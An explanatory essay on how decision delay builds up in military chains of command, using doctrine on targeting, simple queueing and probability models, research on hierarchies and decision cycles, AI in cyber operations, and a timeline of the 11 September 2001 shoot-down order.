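# Decision delay in military chains of command when the opponent acts faster

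## How a decision to use force passes through a chain of command

Armed forces arrange their commanders in levels, from the leader of a patrol up to a president or prime minister, and reserve some decisions about the use of weapons for the upper levels. The *Military Dictionary*, a reprint of US Department of Defense terms, defines the chain of command as the "succession of commanding officers from a superior to a subordinate" through which command passes. It takes time to send reports up the chain, consider them at each level, and send orders back down. Decision latency is the total time from the first usable information about an event to the moment when an authorised order reaches the unit that must act. Even a good order is useless if it arrives after the target has driven off or the incoming missile has landed.

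Engagement authority is the right to order fire at a particular target, held at a named level of command. In US practice it starts with the joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation and may delegate it to subordinates. Rules of engagement are standing instructions on when, against whom and with whose approval troops may use force. Except in self-defence, a soldier with a loaded weapon and the enemy in view may therefore still have to ask for permission to fire.

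### Planned and unplanned strikes

How long it takes to get permission to strike depends a good deal on whether anyone foresaw the target. In deliberate targeting, staffs pick a target early enough to include it in a plan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, they usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing an air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to targets, and crews then carry it out over 24 hours. Five orders are usually in progress at once: one in execution, one or more under assessment, and three at earlier stages of preparation. Once the joint force commander has approved the missions, the commander of the air forces passes engagement authority to the crews. Pilots therefore take off already authorized to strike, and the days of preparation do no harm as long as the target stays where the planners expected it.

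Dynamic targeting deals with targets that staffs found too late to include in the plan, or left out of it. Staffs may have only minutes to do the work. The Air Force warns against equating "deliberate" with fixed targets and "dynamic" with mobile ones, since planners can schedule attacks on most things that move. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022) dropped the older labels "planned" and "immediate", which were perhaps easier to grasp, to match allied usage. On-call targets fall between the two types. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which covers all the US services, defines them as targets against which staffs have planned an attack without setting a time.

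The Joint Chiefs apply the same general intelligence standards to deliberate and dynamic targeting, though staffs may have less detail about a dynamic target before they attack it. To act faster, staffs have to do the checks more quickly, do them earlier, or do several at once.

### One request, from the roadside to the capital

American officers call the process of finding and attacking a single target the kill chain. It has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. While these tasks are under way, the request for permission to use force moves up through the levels of command.

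Suppose an observer on a hill sees a lorry that seems to carry a rocket launcher. It is heading for a town and will reach the first houses in about twenty minutes. The case is fictional, and armies divide the work differently, but the checks come from US doctrine.

The sighting is the find step. To fix the target, the observer has to establish what the lorry is and where it is, and someone has to estimate how long it will stay exposed. Italy attached a note to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) stating that, in dynamic targeting, positive identification always belongs to the fix step. Position can be established more or less precisely, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's separate doctrine on close air support (attacks by aircraft near friendly troops) sorts errors in target coordinates into six classes. In the best class, there is a 90 per cent chance that the target lies within 20 feet (6 metres)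 of the stated point on the ground; in the worst, the error exceeds 1,000 feet (305 metres). An attack in a crowded town with friendly units on several sides requires a precise fix, while an attack in open country often does not. Under the same doctrine, controllers should not delay an attack to get more accuracy than the weapon and the situation require.

The observer's report goes by radio to the battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. Its staff continuously track friendly positions, scouts, unit boundaries, no-fire areas and the lines along which their own artillery is firing. They see that one of their reconnaissance teams is close to the road and warn it to keep away. The battalion has no weapon that can reach the lorry, so it asks for an aircraft.

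Officers at brigade headquarters, which commands several battalions, weigh the request against others and check for conflicts with artillery fire and other aircraft. A military lawyer advises the commander on whether the proposed strike complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the commander makes the decision.

The theatre headquarters runs the whole campaign and controls the aircraft. Its staff check the lorry and its surroundings against the no-strike list, estimate the harm to civilians, and choose an aircraft and a weapon according to range, fuel, weather, munitions and enemy air defences. They also decide which planned mission will lose its aircraft. All this is part of the target step, which the Air Force says can be the longest of the six because it has so many requirements.

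By now the lorry is close to the houses, and the estimate of civilian harm may exceed the government's threshold. If it does, the lorry counts as a sensitive target. A target can also be sensitive because attacking it would have political repercussions. Some sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander, so an officer telephones the capital, and a minister consents on condition that the aircraft attacks before the lorry enters the town.

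The order then passes back down the chain to the crew. The Joint Chiefs require that the crew receive and understand it, and identity checks continue until the attack. Decision latency ends when the authorised order reaches the crew, so it excludes the flight to the road and the fall of the bomb. The assess step follows, using sensors to check the result. Throughout, somebody must keep the lorry in view. If the sensors lose it, the staff have to repeat the fix step and possibly the find step, so a slow approval can undo work already finished.

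Few requests need to go this far up the chain of command. The crew of an armed drone, for example, can find a target and fix its location almost simultaneously, and can sometimes attack it without lengthy coordination.

### What the checks buy

Each level of command that handled the decision about the lorry added something that the people below could not supply, and part of that was knowledge. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, argue that commanders depend so heavily on their staffs because military decisions have become too complex and changeable for one person to grasp quickly and accurately.

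The chain also keeps units from harming one another. During the battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, communication broke down between Marine units, other ground forces and aircraft, and an American A-10 attacked a Marine unit by mistake. The chain also allocates scarce forces. An aircraft sent after the lorry is unavailable for another target, and without a common headquarters two units may both attack the same lorry while a more dangerous one drives on. The chain also keeps force under political control. Rules of engagement apply national policy to each patrol, and certain decisions go up to the government because the target is classed as sensitive.

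Existing checks on the use of force can fail. In 2015 US forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Madison and colleagues attribute the attack to inadequate intelligence, poor communication and a failure to positively identify the target, and say the attackers did not follow the rules of engagement correctly. Their short summaries of this case and Nasiriyah illustrate what goes wrong without coordination or identification, but do not show whether more time or another level of approval would have helped.

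These steps take time, and the Air Force acknowledges that rushing them carries risks. With less time, staffs coordinate less, and friendly fire, civilian casualties and duplicate attacks become more likely. Crews may attack with whatever munition they are carrying, give less thought to fuse settings or the direction of approach, and have less jamming and escort to protect them. But waiting risks losing the target or leaving it free to kill friendly troops. The Air Force advises commanders to settle how much risk they will accept before they have to decide about a particular target.

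### The OODA loop and four sources of delay

The best-known model of speed in war came out of air combat. In the early 1970s John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described decision-making as a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. In the orientation step, people make sense of what they have observed, using their training, experience, culture and powers of analysis. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* treats this step as central to the theory. Boyd claimed that the side that completes its cycle faster and more coherently gains the advantage, because its opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed. The war in Ukraine offers some evidence on whether the faster side does win.

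The loop describes one decision-maker, such as a fighter pilot who observes, orients, decides and acts alone. With the lorry, the observer observed, the minister decided and an aircrew acted, while people at four or five levels each did their own orienting, mostly from somebody else's summary. Boyd considered hierarchy elsewhere, but his four steps don't include asking for permission. The kill chain includes approval as a single line within the target step, regardless of how many officers have to agree.

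For cases with several levels it helps to split decision latency by cause.

| Source of delay | What it looks like with the lorry | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information | The observer waits for a clear view; a drone flies over for a second look | More sensors, or software that sorts what they collect |
| Passing it on | The radio net is busy; each staff rewrites the report | Direct data links, fewer relays |
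| Waiting for someone with authority | The minister is in a meeting | A deputy on call, or authority at a lower level |
| Making up one's mind | The commander has the facts and the right to decide, and hesitates over the houses | Clear criteria, rehearsal, better advice |

These kinds of delay can overlap in practice. A commander who asks for one more drone pass is getting information, and may also be putting off a decision. Distinguishing them still matters because a remedy for one can leave the others unchanged. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Department of War launched "Agent Network", in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers data and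 proposes targets or plans but leaves the formal decision to a person. Such software could save many minutes on the first row of the table and some on the last, but it would not shorten the wait for a minister who is in a meeting. The combined effect of the separate delays, and of requests queuing for the same officer, can be calculated.

### Ways of arranging authority

The wait for authority, the third row, depends on who has to agree and when. Under case-by-case approval, a unit asks permission each time and holds its fire until it gets an answer. Air defence has a strict version, centralised control, in which a higher headquarters assigns each target directly to the unit that will fire. Superiors see every decision before it takes effect, which delays each one until they respond.

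Under a veto system, a request goes ahead unless a level of command objects, so each level adds delay only when it intervenes. In the US Marine Corps, for example, a ground unit that needs immediate air support can send its request straight to the centre that directs the aircraft. The fire-support staffs at the levels in between listen on the same radio net and may modify or refuse the request. If they stay silent, it goes ahead. The weakness is that they may be silent because they did not hear the request.

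In pre-delegation, a superior authorises a lower level in advance to act under stated conditions without asking again. A joint force commander can delegate authority over urgent targets to the air commander, who can pass it to the officer running the day's operations. Aircrews can receive it too, along with the criteria a target must meet before they release a weapon. The Joint Chiefs and the Air Force both favour placing authority where the best information is, provided the people there can speak directly to the crews who will attack. In the lorry's case, a standing order might have let the battalion direct an aircraft against any rocket launcher more than a kilometre from a house. But someone has to write the conditions before seeing the case. If the launcher turns out to be a water pump, or a ceasefire begins that morning, the authority remains in force until somebody withdraws it and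 the unit hears of the change.

Mission command goes further and leaves the conditions largely open. Superiors state the purpose, and subordinates choose how to achieve it. NATO's definition speaks of "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* reasonably finds that wording too weak, since subordinates carry out the orders even in the centralised Russian style, which it calls "detailed command". On its reading, subordinates must also be free to decide. The article traces the idea to nineteenth-century Prussia, where generals could no longer direct a battle from the centre once distances and speeds had grown. Boyd later described the German practice as a contract, in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent in return for wide freedom over the means. The US Air Force has adopted mission command partly because it expects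 opponents to disrupt its communications, which would leave units unable to ask headquarters for instructions.

This freedom takes preparation. Madison and colleagues describe two kinds of briefing that US Army commanders hold before an operation. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, so that misunderstandings come out early. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out their part. These meetings reduce the time spent on the radio later.

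Mission command also leaves the rules of engagement in force. A battalion commander who knows that the purpose is to protect the town may send scouts, block the road or call for an aircraft without consulting anyone about the method. If the strike needs a minister's consent because of the houses, the commander must still get it.

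## How delays add up in a sequence of approvals

The request to attack the lorry went through the battalion, the brigade, the theatre headquarters and the capital. Suppose each level took 5 minutes and started only when the level below had finished. The approvals would take 20 minutes in total, which is how long the lorry needs to reach the first houses. The figures in this example and the calculations that follow are invented for illustration.

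### Approvals in series

Often nobody knows when a target will leave. A simple model is the exponential distribution, in which a target's chance of leaving in the next minute is the same however long it has already stayed. If targets stay 15 minutes on average, the chance that one is still there after t minutes is e^(−t/15). That chance is 72 per cent after one 5-minute approval and 26 per cent after four. Each approval multiplies the chance by 0.72, so the first lowers it by 28 percentage points and the fourth by only about 10. Cutting one level from a chain of four therefore raises the chance by fewer points than cutting one from a chain of two.

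Reviewers also send requests back with questions. If every review has a one-in-four chance of this, and the reviewer then needs another 5 minutes, the chance of still finding the target falls from 26 to 18 per cent. If the four approvals take 5 minutes each on average but vary at random (again exponentially), only 57 per cent of requests get through within the average total of 20 minutes.

Asking all four levels at once would cut the wait to 5 minutes if every review took exactly that long. If review times varied, the crew would have to wait for the slowest of the four, which takes a little over 10 minutes on average. But some approvals depend on others. For example, a minister cannot weigh the risk to civilians until the theatre staff have estimated it.

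### A queue at one officer's desk

So far each approver has been free when the request arrived. If requests come at random times and some take longer than others, they queue. In the simplest queueing model, the mean time from a request's arrival to the answer is 1/(μ − λ), where λ is the average number of requests that arrive per hour and μ is the average number the approver could review in an hour of continuous work. An approver who needs 5 minutes per request on average can review 12 an hour. The mean time to an answer is then 10 minutes if 6 requests arrive per hour, and an hour if 11 do.

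The officer still spends only 5 minutes on each request, but when 11 requests arrive an hour, the officer has only 5 spare minutes in every hour to clear the backlog that builds up when several arrive together.

More detections can lead to fewer successful strikes. Suppose again that targets stay 15 minutes on average, that the officer approves every request in order of arrival, and that nobody tells the officer which targets have gone. At 6 requests an hour, 60 per cent of the targets are still there when approval comes, or 3.6 an hour. At 11 requests an hour, the share drops to 20 per cent, or 2.2 an hour. The number of targets still there peaks at 4 an hour, when the officer receives 8 requests an hour. Above that rate it falls, because the officer spends more and more time on targets that have already left.

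To keep the mean time at 10 minutes with 11 requests an hour, the officer would have to cut the average review from 5 minutes to about 3.5, leaving nearly a third less time to think about each strike. Adding a second officer with the same authority would work better. If the two shared one queue and each still averaged 5 minutes a review, the mean time would fall to a little over 6 minutes. Someone could also remove requests whose targets have gone, provided a sensor is still tracking those targets.

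The formula gives a long-run average, so a brief rush would not produce an hour's wait. But requests tend to come in bursts, because fighting does, and bursts lengthen queues. Either way, faster detection moves the bottleneck to the approver, which matters for AI-supported targeting of the kind US forces used against Iran in 2026.

### Speeding up one stage

Suppose a decision takes 60 minutes, with 40 spent on staff work and 20 on waiting for people with authority. If software does the staff work ten times faster, the decision takes 24 minutes, which is only two and a half times faster overall. Even if the staff work were instant, the decision would still take 20 minutes. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who applied it to computers with several processors.

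For targets that stay 15 minutes on average, the original hour leaves a 2 per cent chance that the target is still there. The faster software raises this to 20 per cent, but even perfect software could not raise it above 26 per cent. Combining the faster software with half the wait for authority would bring the total to 14 minutes and the chance to 39 per cent. Calculating the saving for the whole decision therefore requires knowing how long every other step takes, as well as a measured speed for the planning software, such as the US Air Force obtained in its 2025 trials.

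### Planning time for the lowest unit

Delays also add up when orders travel downwards. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0* (2014), a field manual on the work of commanders and staffs, says that a headquarters should use no more than one third of the available time for its own planning and leave the rest to the units below. *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a later Army handbook for planners, repeats the rule and counts planning time from when a headquarters receives the higher order to when it issues its own.

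Suppose that 72 hours remain before an attack, and that a corps, a division, a brigade and a battalion plan one after the other. Each follows the one-third/two-thirds rule and uses a third of the time left. The corps takes 24 hours, the division 16, the brigade about 11 and the battalion about 7, for a total of about 58. The company gets the remaining 72 × (2/3)⁴, or about 14 hours, for its own planning, rehearsals, movement and sleep.

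Esli Pitts, a retired US Army colonel who spent years observing battalions in exercises at Hohenfels in Germany, reports in *Planning* (2025) that inexperienced staffs consistently failed to leave subordinates the two thirds of the remaining time that the rule gives them. Many of these staffs had only just formed and were going through the formal planning process for the first or second time. If each of the four headquarters takes half the remaining time instead of a third, the company is left with four and a half hours, and in practice it may have less. In *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (2025), written for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, Joe Perez notes that junior leaders get four to eight hours for planning exercises in Army courses but may get only one to two when a changed order arrives.

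The U.S. Army's main remedy is parallel planning, in which several levels plan the same operation at nearly the same time. As soon as a headquarters receives a mission, it sends down a warning order with the type of operation, the general location and a first timetable. The Army advises that a spoken warning now saves more time than a written one an hour later. The company can then check vehicles or send out scouts long before the full order arrives, so the 14 hours covers only the time after that order arrives. However, the company risks preparing for something that the higher headquarters later changes. The biggest saving comes from developing only one plan instead of comparing several. The Army reserves this for when very little time is left, because the choice then rests largely on the commander's intuition.

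More time does not guarantee a better plan. Pitts watched an airborne battalion whose staff had written their order for seizing an airfield weeks in advance. They had planned the parachute drop in detail, but for the airfield itself they had little more than a route and a circle on the map, and the commander lost control of the fight. Afterwards, the same people drew up a much better plan in 15 minutes. In another exercise, a British commander issued only a statement of intent. Two tank companies followed it and attacked vigorously, but on a wide front and without supporting each other, and the enemy defeated them one at a time. These are one observer's recollections, so they don't show how often such things happen. Still, the British case is a useful warning that under mission command, a commander who skips staff work to save time may skip the planning that gets units to support each other.

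### What economists found about hierarchies

Economists have studied a similar problem in firms. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Roy Radner (1993) treated managers as processors of limited capacity and judged an organisation by how many managers it needs and how long it takes from receiving information to carrying out a decision. Elisabeth Schulte and Hans Peter Grüner (2003) explain and extend Radner's model in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*. The task in their paper is to find the best of N options by comparing them two at a time, and a manager handles one option per unit of time.

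Radner's fastest arrangement divides N options equally among P managers. After N/P units of time, each manager has one option left. Half the managers then pass theirs to the other half, who compare it with their own, and the remaining managers repeat this until one holds the best option. The whole process takes N/P + log₂P units of time. It is fast because superiors work from the start instead of waiting for reports. But extra managers help less and less. For 56 options, 8 managers need 10 units of time, while 32 still need about 7.

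Schulte and Grüner added the possibility that a manager mistakenly discards the better of two options. The fastest arrangement also makes fewer errors than slower ones, because the best option has to survive fewer comparisons on its way to the top. The table applies their model's rules to 56 options, with managers who get one comparison in ten wrong.

| Arrangement | Managers | Units of time | Chance of choosing the best option |
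|---|---|---|---|
| One person does everything | 1 | 56 | 16% |
| Pyramid in which each superior has two subordinates | 7 | 18 | 40% |
| One chief with seven subordinates | 8 | 15 | 44% |
| Radner's fastest arrangement | 8 | 10 | 49% |

Some staff work resembles this task, such as sorting through dozens of sightings to find the most urgent. Good organisation can make a hierarchy both faster and more accurate at such work. Approval is different because each level looks at the same request, and nobody can divide it into eight parts.

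Schulte and Grüner summarise an older model by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. In a hierarchy, a proposal that passes one test must then pass a second, while in the alternative, a rejected proposal gets another chance with someone else. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad proposals but also fewer good ones. For example, a reviewer might approve 90 per cent of the strikes that should go ahead and, by mistake, 30 per cent of those that should not. Four such reviewers in a row would approve fewer than 1 per cent of the bad strikes, but they would also reject about a third of the good ones.

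When the delays from the first example are added, with 5 minutes for each review and targets that stay 15 minutes on average, one reviewer approves 64 per cent of the good strikes while the target is still there, and four reviewers approve 17 per cent. Whether the extra reviewers are worth the lost strikes depends on how bad a wrong strike is and whether the reviewers really make independent mistakes. In the lorry's case, most of them were reading somebody else's summary, so an error by the observer could pass all four.

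Information also ages while people collect and combine it. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) models a firm that must keep estimating the total of many changing quantities, such as the demand at each of its sales offices. A large firm benefits because random errors partly cancel out and information about one office may help to predict demand at another. But combining the figures takes time, and using recent information about one office limits how much recent information the firm can use about the others. Copying the procedures of several small firms would not solve this, because somebody would still have to add up their forecasts. A headquarters that combines reports from ten battalions faces the same difficulty, so its picture covers more ground than a battalion commander's but is older.

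Van Zandt and Radner do not conclude that bigger organisations are always slower. A decision can combine fresh information about some things with older information about others, and under some of their assumptions large organisations do better at any size. Their model allows only one central decision or several uncoordinated ones, whereas an army always needs some of both. Van Zandt's later *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* allows decisions at several levels of one hierarchy. Organisations can then grow larger, but accumulated delay and administrative cost still limit their size. The faster the environment changes, the smaller the best hierarchy becomes. This supports giving lower levels more authority when the opponent is quick, at least where they can manage with less coordination.

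*Exploring hierarchy in dynamic environments* (2024), a Santa Fe Institute article on a computer simulation by Stan Rhodes and colleagues, reports more favourable results for hierarchy. In most scenarios, hierarchical teams did better than teams without a hierarchy, as long as workers could judge the manager's input for themselves when deciding what to do. This is close to the idea behind mission command, though the simulated workers had no rules of engagement to follow.

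### Two decision cycles in opposition

The models of hierarchy have no enemy. A group of researchers including Alexander Kalloniatis and Mathew Zuparic has tried to put one in by turning Boyd's loop into mathematics. They picture each decision-maker as a point moving round a circle, where one lap is one complete cycle. They borrow the equations from the Kuramoto model, which physicists use to study how oscillators such as pendulums fall into step. In a simplified form, the speed of decision-maker i is

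dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ + φᵢⱼ)

Here θ is a person's position on the circle, ω is their natural speed, and K is how strongly person i responds to person j. The angle φ is the lead that i wants over j. The sine term is zero when i has exactly that lead, and otherwise pulls i towards that lead. Colleagues try to keep in step with each other, with no lead either way, while opponents each want to be ahead.

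The simplest case has one person on each side. If Blue and Red have the same natural speed, respond equally strongly and each want to be 30 degrees ahead of the other, they end up level. If Red ignores Blue, Blue gets the full 30-degree lead. If one side is naturally much faster, the gap never settles and the faster side keeps lapping the other.

*Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators* (2020), by Zuparic, Kalloniatis and colleagues, models three networks, Blue, Red and Green. It distinguishes a few strategic leaders from a larger number of tactical members. Blue deals with Green through the leaders, and Red deals with Green through the tactical members. For some combinations of speed, connection and desired lead, Blue stays ahead of Red. So in this model, being ahead depends on who is connected to whom as well as on how fast each person works.

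*Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (2023) combines the decision cycles with the Lanchester equations, a century-old description of how two forces wear each other down, and gives the side that is ahead in its decision cycle an advantage in the fighting. That advantage is an assumption based on Boyd, so the model can be used to explore how large the effect might be, but not to confirm that Boyd was right. A related paper, *Mathematical modelling of decision cycles in a competitive environment with neutral parties* (2022), notes that earlier work in this line studied how decision-makers synchronise without representing what the decisions were for.

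Because the models place each side on a circle, they also treat a side that is a whole lap ahead as level with its opponent. The members of these networks influence each other continuously, and none has to wait for permission. The models therefore describe the speed of staffs that cooperate well rather than the delays of a chain of command.

*Ciberseguridad Inteligente* (2015), a Spanish-language work on cyber security, criticises the OODA loop for counting only the time spent on deciding, and favours a control model by the psychologist Berndt Brehmer that adds other delays. In control engineering terms, dead time is the wait before an action has any effect, the time constant describes how slowly the effect then builds up, and information delay is the wait before the commander learns of it. Some of these delays lie outside decision latency, but they still matter because a commander who decides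 again before the effects of the last order are visible may correct a problem that was already going away.

### Hierarchies and flat teams in the laboratory

Experiments can at least test whether people in a hierarchy are slower. ELICIT is a computer game in which players share clues to work out who will carry out a fictitious terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. Each player gets two clues at the start, a third after 5 minutes and a fourth after 10. No player has enough clues to solve the problem alone, and the whole team cannot solve it until the last clues arrive.

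Edward Powley and Mark Nissen of the Naval Postgraduate School ran the game with 136 graduate students, who were military officers and government employees from the United States and allied countries. *Trust-Mistrust as a Design Contingency* (2009) describes the experiment. The students played in groups of 17. Some groups formed a hierarchy with a senior leader, four team leaders and twelve team members. Each team worked on one of the four questions and could see only the shared screen for that question, while the senior leader could see all four screens. Other groups formed an "edge" organisation, a flat team in which everybody could work on anything and share with anyone. The term comes from David Alberts and Richard Hayes, who argued in 2003 for moving information and decisions to the edges of military organisations.

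Powley and Nissen also used the instructions to vary trust. Some groups read that their members were capable and shared information freely. Others read that their members often withheld information, and were warned to beware of "moles and free-riders".

Across both levels of trust, flat teams were not significantly faster than hierarchies (p = 0.271), though they were more accurate (p = 0.017). Flat teams with high trust performed best, and were both faster and more accurate than high-trust hierarchies. When trust was low, hierarchies were faster and about as accurate as flat teams. Oddly, hierarchies were slower when their members trusted each other. Powley and Nissen call that result controversial and want the experiment repeated, with a more careful check that the instructions changed how much people trusted one another.

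There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The analysis treats the players almost as if they had worked separately, but they worked in only eight groups, so one quick or confused group could shift the average for its type. The differences between conditions account for about a fifth of the variation in speed and, based on the published sums of squares, about an eighth of the variation in accuracy. The hierarchy was also unusually restrictive because the software stopped its members from seeing other teams' clues, while many real headquarters share far more information.

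The ELICIT game tests how long people take to gather and pass on information. It leaves out the wait for approval, because every player could submit an answer at any time without permission. The results do suggest that removing levels of command is risky where people distrust one another, as allies or rival services sometimes do.

More communication improves only some parts of the work. The political scientist David Lazer and co-authors had people solve complex problems in networks of 16. When neighbours in the network were closely connected to each other, they gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories about it. A staff that shares everything quickly may therefore settle early on one explanation.

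### Fast tactics and slow decisions in cyber operations

Cyber operations are an especially clear example of the limits of speeding up one stage, because computers already carry out much of the action. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn (2025) notes that scanning a network, downloading malicious software and changing a user's permissions already happen at machine speed, so AI can do little to hurry them. Signals cannot travel faster than light, some algorithms are already as efficient as they can be, and attackers may have to go slowly to avoid detection. Large neural networks are also slow compared with other software.

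AI can help more with tactical work that takes people a long time, such as finding a vulnerability, reverse-engineering a program, or writing a patch. Suppose that preparing an operation takes three days and getting approval takes two. If AI makes the preparation ten times faster, the total falls from five days to 2.3, and approval's share of it rises from 40 per cent to 87 per cent.

Lohn thinks much of that approval time would remain even if very capable machines could make the decision, because the choices are social as well as technical. The people with a stake in an operation often want different things and may not have said what they want, so somebody has to find out. For a cyber operation, this could mean asking whether a foreign network also serves a hospital, or whether an intelligence agency would rather keep reading an opponent's messages than cut them off.

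Defenders face similar delays. An intruder who is only spying looks much like one preparing to cause damage, and a government may want to know which it is before it responds. Attackers have often dealt with their own delays by breaking in early and keeping the access until they need it. Lohn suggests that if AI cuts the time needed to gain access from days to hours, attackers could wait to break in until they want to attack. The defender would then have less time to notice the preparations.

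Lohn argues that the speed of operations at the upper levels depends mostly on how much people are willing to delegate. They may delegate decisions to machines because they fear that an opponent already has, whether or not that is true and whether or not their own machines are ready. Lohn calls these assessments preliminary, and this one is a prediction about how governments will behave. But it fits the way delays add up, because once the technical work takes hours, the largest remaining time saving is in the approvals, and a government that believes it is losing a race will try to shorten them.

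## 11 September 2001: a shoot-down order that did not reach the pilots

On the morning of 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four airliners over the eastern United States. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon. The fourth, United Airlines Flight 93, was heading for Washington when its passengers attacked the hijackers, and it crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. Several minutes later Vice President Dick Cheney, not knowing it had crashed, authorised fighters to shoot it down.

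Investigators could time most of the steps to the nearest minute from radar data, logs and tapes. The basic reconstruction is *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a June 2004 staff statement from the independent 9/11 Commission.

### A procedure for slower hijackings

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a civilian agency, controls air traffic in the United States. In 2001 it had 22 regional control centres, a national Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, and a headquarters in Washington. NORAD, a joint US-Canadian military command, defends the airspace. Its orders went from Colorado to a regional headquarters in Florida, and from there to the Northeast Air Defense Sector in Rome, New York, which directed the fighters. The sector had four armed fighters on alert for about a quarter of the country, two at Otis in Massachusetts and two at Langley in Virginia.

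*The First 109 Minutes* (Jones, 2011), a history written for the US Air Force, describes how the FAA was supposed to get military help. A controller would tell a supervisor, who would tell the centre's operations manager. The report would then go to a regional office, FAA headquarters, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the office of the secretary of defense. If that office agreed, orders would come back down through NORAD to the sector. Fighters would then follow five miles behind the hijacked aircraft and watch it, and the procedure made no provision for shooting it down. The officials who wrote the procedure expected that the pilot would report the hijacking and that they would have time to deal with it.

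The procedure had been good enough in 1993, when a man with a starting pistol hijacked a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt and forced the pilot to fly to New York. The White House at first opposed sending fighters, and none got behind the airliner for over six hours. But the hijacking lasted eleven and a half hours and ended peacefully.

On 11 September, controllers at the FAA's Boston Center skipped most of these steps and telephoned the sector directly at 8:38 about the first hijacked aircraft, American Airlines Flight 11. Colonel Robert Marr, who commanded the sector, asked Major General Larry Arnold in Florida for permission to launch the Otis fighters. Arnold told him to go ahead and said they would get permission later. The airliner hit the World Trade Center nine minutes after Boston's call, before the fighters had taken off. In its final report, the 9/11 Commission found that the sector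 had no advance notice of the other three hijackings.

### How the report of United 93 travelled

At 9:28 a controller at the FAA's Cleveland Center heard sounds of a struggle over the radio. At 9:32 he heard a man say there was a bomb on board, and he told his supervisor. The news had reached FAA headquarters by 9:34.

About two minutes later, Cleveland asked the Command Center whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to contact a nearby military base itself. The Command Center replied that people well above them had to make that decision and were working on it. At 9:46 the Command Center told headquarters that the aircraft was 29 minutes from Washington. At 9:49 it asked whether headquarters wanted to think about launching fighters. The person at headquarters did not know and said everybody had just left the room. At 9:53 two senior officials were still discussing it.

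Headquarters never asked. At 10:07, a military liaison officer at Cleveland, unaware that the aircraft had crashed four minutes earlier, gave the sector its last known position. The sector learned of the crash at 10:15.

At the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator on the day of the attacks, tried to explain the lack of communication between the FAA and the Pentagon. At 9:20 the FAA had opened its usual conference call for hijackings and added the Pentagon's command centre. Belger had been through dozens of hijackings in which the Pentagon listened to that call, so he assumed it was listening to this one and was too busy to check. Officers at the Pentagon were running their own conference call. They tried to connect the FAA but had equipment problems and trouble finding secure telephone numbers. An FAA representative did not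 join until 10:17, and had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people responsible for them.

The FAA made some decisions quickly that morning. At 9:25, the Command Center stopped all take-offs nationwide while executives at headquarters were still discussing whether to do so. At 9:42 its operations manager, Ben Sliney, who was on his first day in the job, heard about the Pentagon and ordered every aircraft in the country to land. About 4,500 landed safely. Sliney testified that he believed he had the authority to give both orders. Seven minutes after the second order, the Command Center asked headquarters whether to think about scrambling fighters. Its staff could evidently decide quickly, but they thought someone else had to make the decision about fighters.

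### How the order travelled

Cheney reached the shelter under the White House at about 9:58. He and President George W. Bush, who was aboard Air Force One, remembered a call in which the President agreed that pilots could shoot down hijacked airliners. The Commission's staff found no documentary evidence of that call, though the records are incomplete.

At 10:02 the Secret Service, which had its own line to the FAA, began reporting an aircraft heading for Washington. The aircraft was United 93. The agents were watching its projected path instead of its actual radar return, so their display showed it still flying after it had crashed. Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told Cheney that the aircraft was 80 miles away and asked for authority to engage it. Cheney gave it, by one account almost immediately. A few minutes later the aide returned, said the aircraft was 60 miles away, and asked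 again. Cheney again said yes. Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, then suggested checking with the President, who confirmed the order in a two-minute call that began at 10:18.

Between 10:14 and 10:19 a lieutenant colonel at the White House told the Pentagon several times that fighters could engage the aircraft if they could verify that it was hijacked. It is unclear how the order got from the Pentagon to Florida. At 10:31 Arnold had his staff post a message in a NORAD chat log saying that the Vice President had cleared them to intercept suspicious aircraft and shoot them down if they did not respond. The order no longer required a verified hijacking, so it might have applied to an airliner with a broken radio.

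The sector's officers did not pass the message to the fighters over Washington. Marr told the Commission's staff that he was unaware of its ramifications, and two of his officers said they were unsure what the pilots would or should do with it. The pilots' only orders were to identify aircraft by type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney told Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, that the pilots had their instructions and that he understood they had already shot down "a couple of aircraft". Rumsfeld normally came next after the President in the chain of command, but he was still learning what had been ordered.

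The table divides the delay among the sources used for the lorry.

| Step | Time taken | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Struggle on the radio (9:28) to FAA headquarters (9:34) | 6 minutes | Getting information, then passing it on |
| FAA headquarters to the sector (10:07) | 33 minutes | Waiting for someone with authority to request fighters; passing it on |
| First report to the shelter (10:02) to the request for authority (10:10–10:15) | 8–13 minutes | Unclear |
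| The request to Cheney's answer | Seconds | Making up one's mind |
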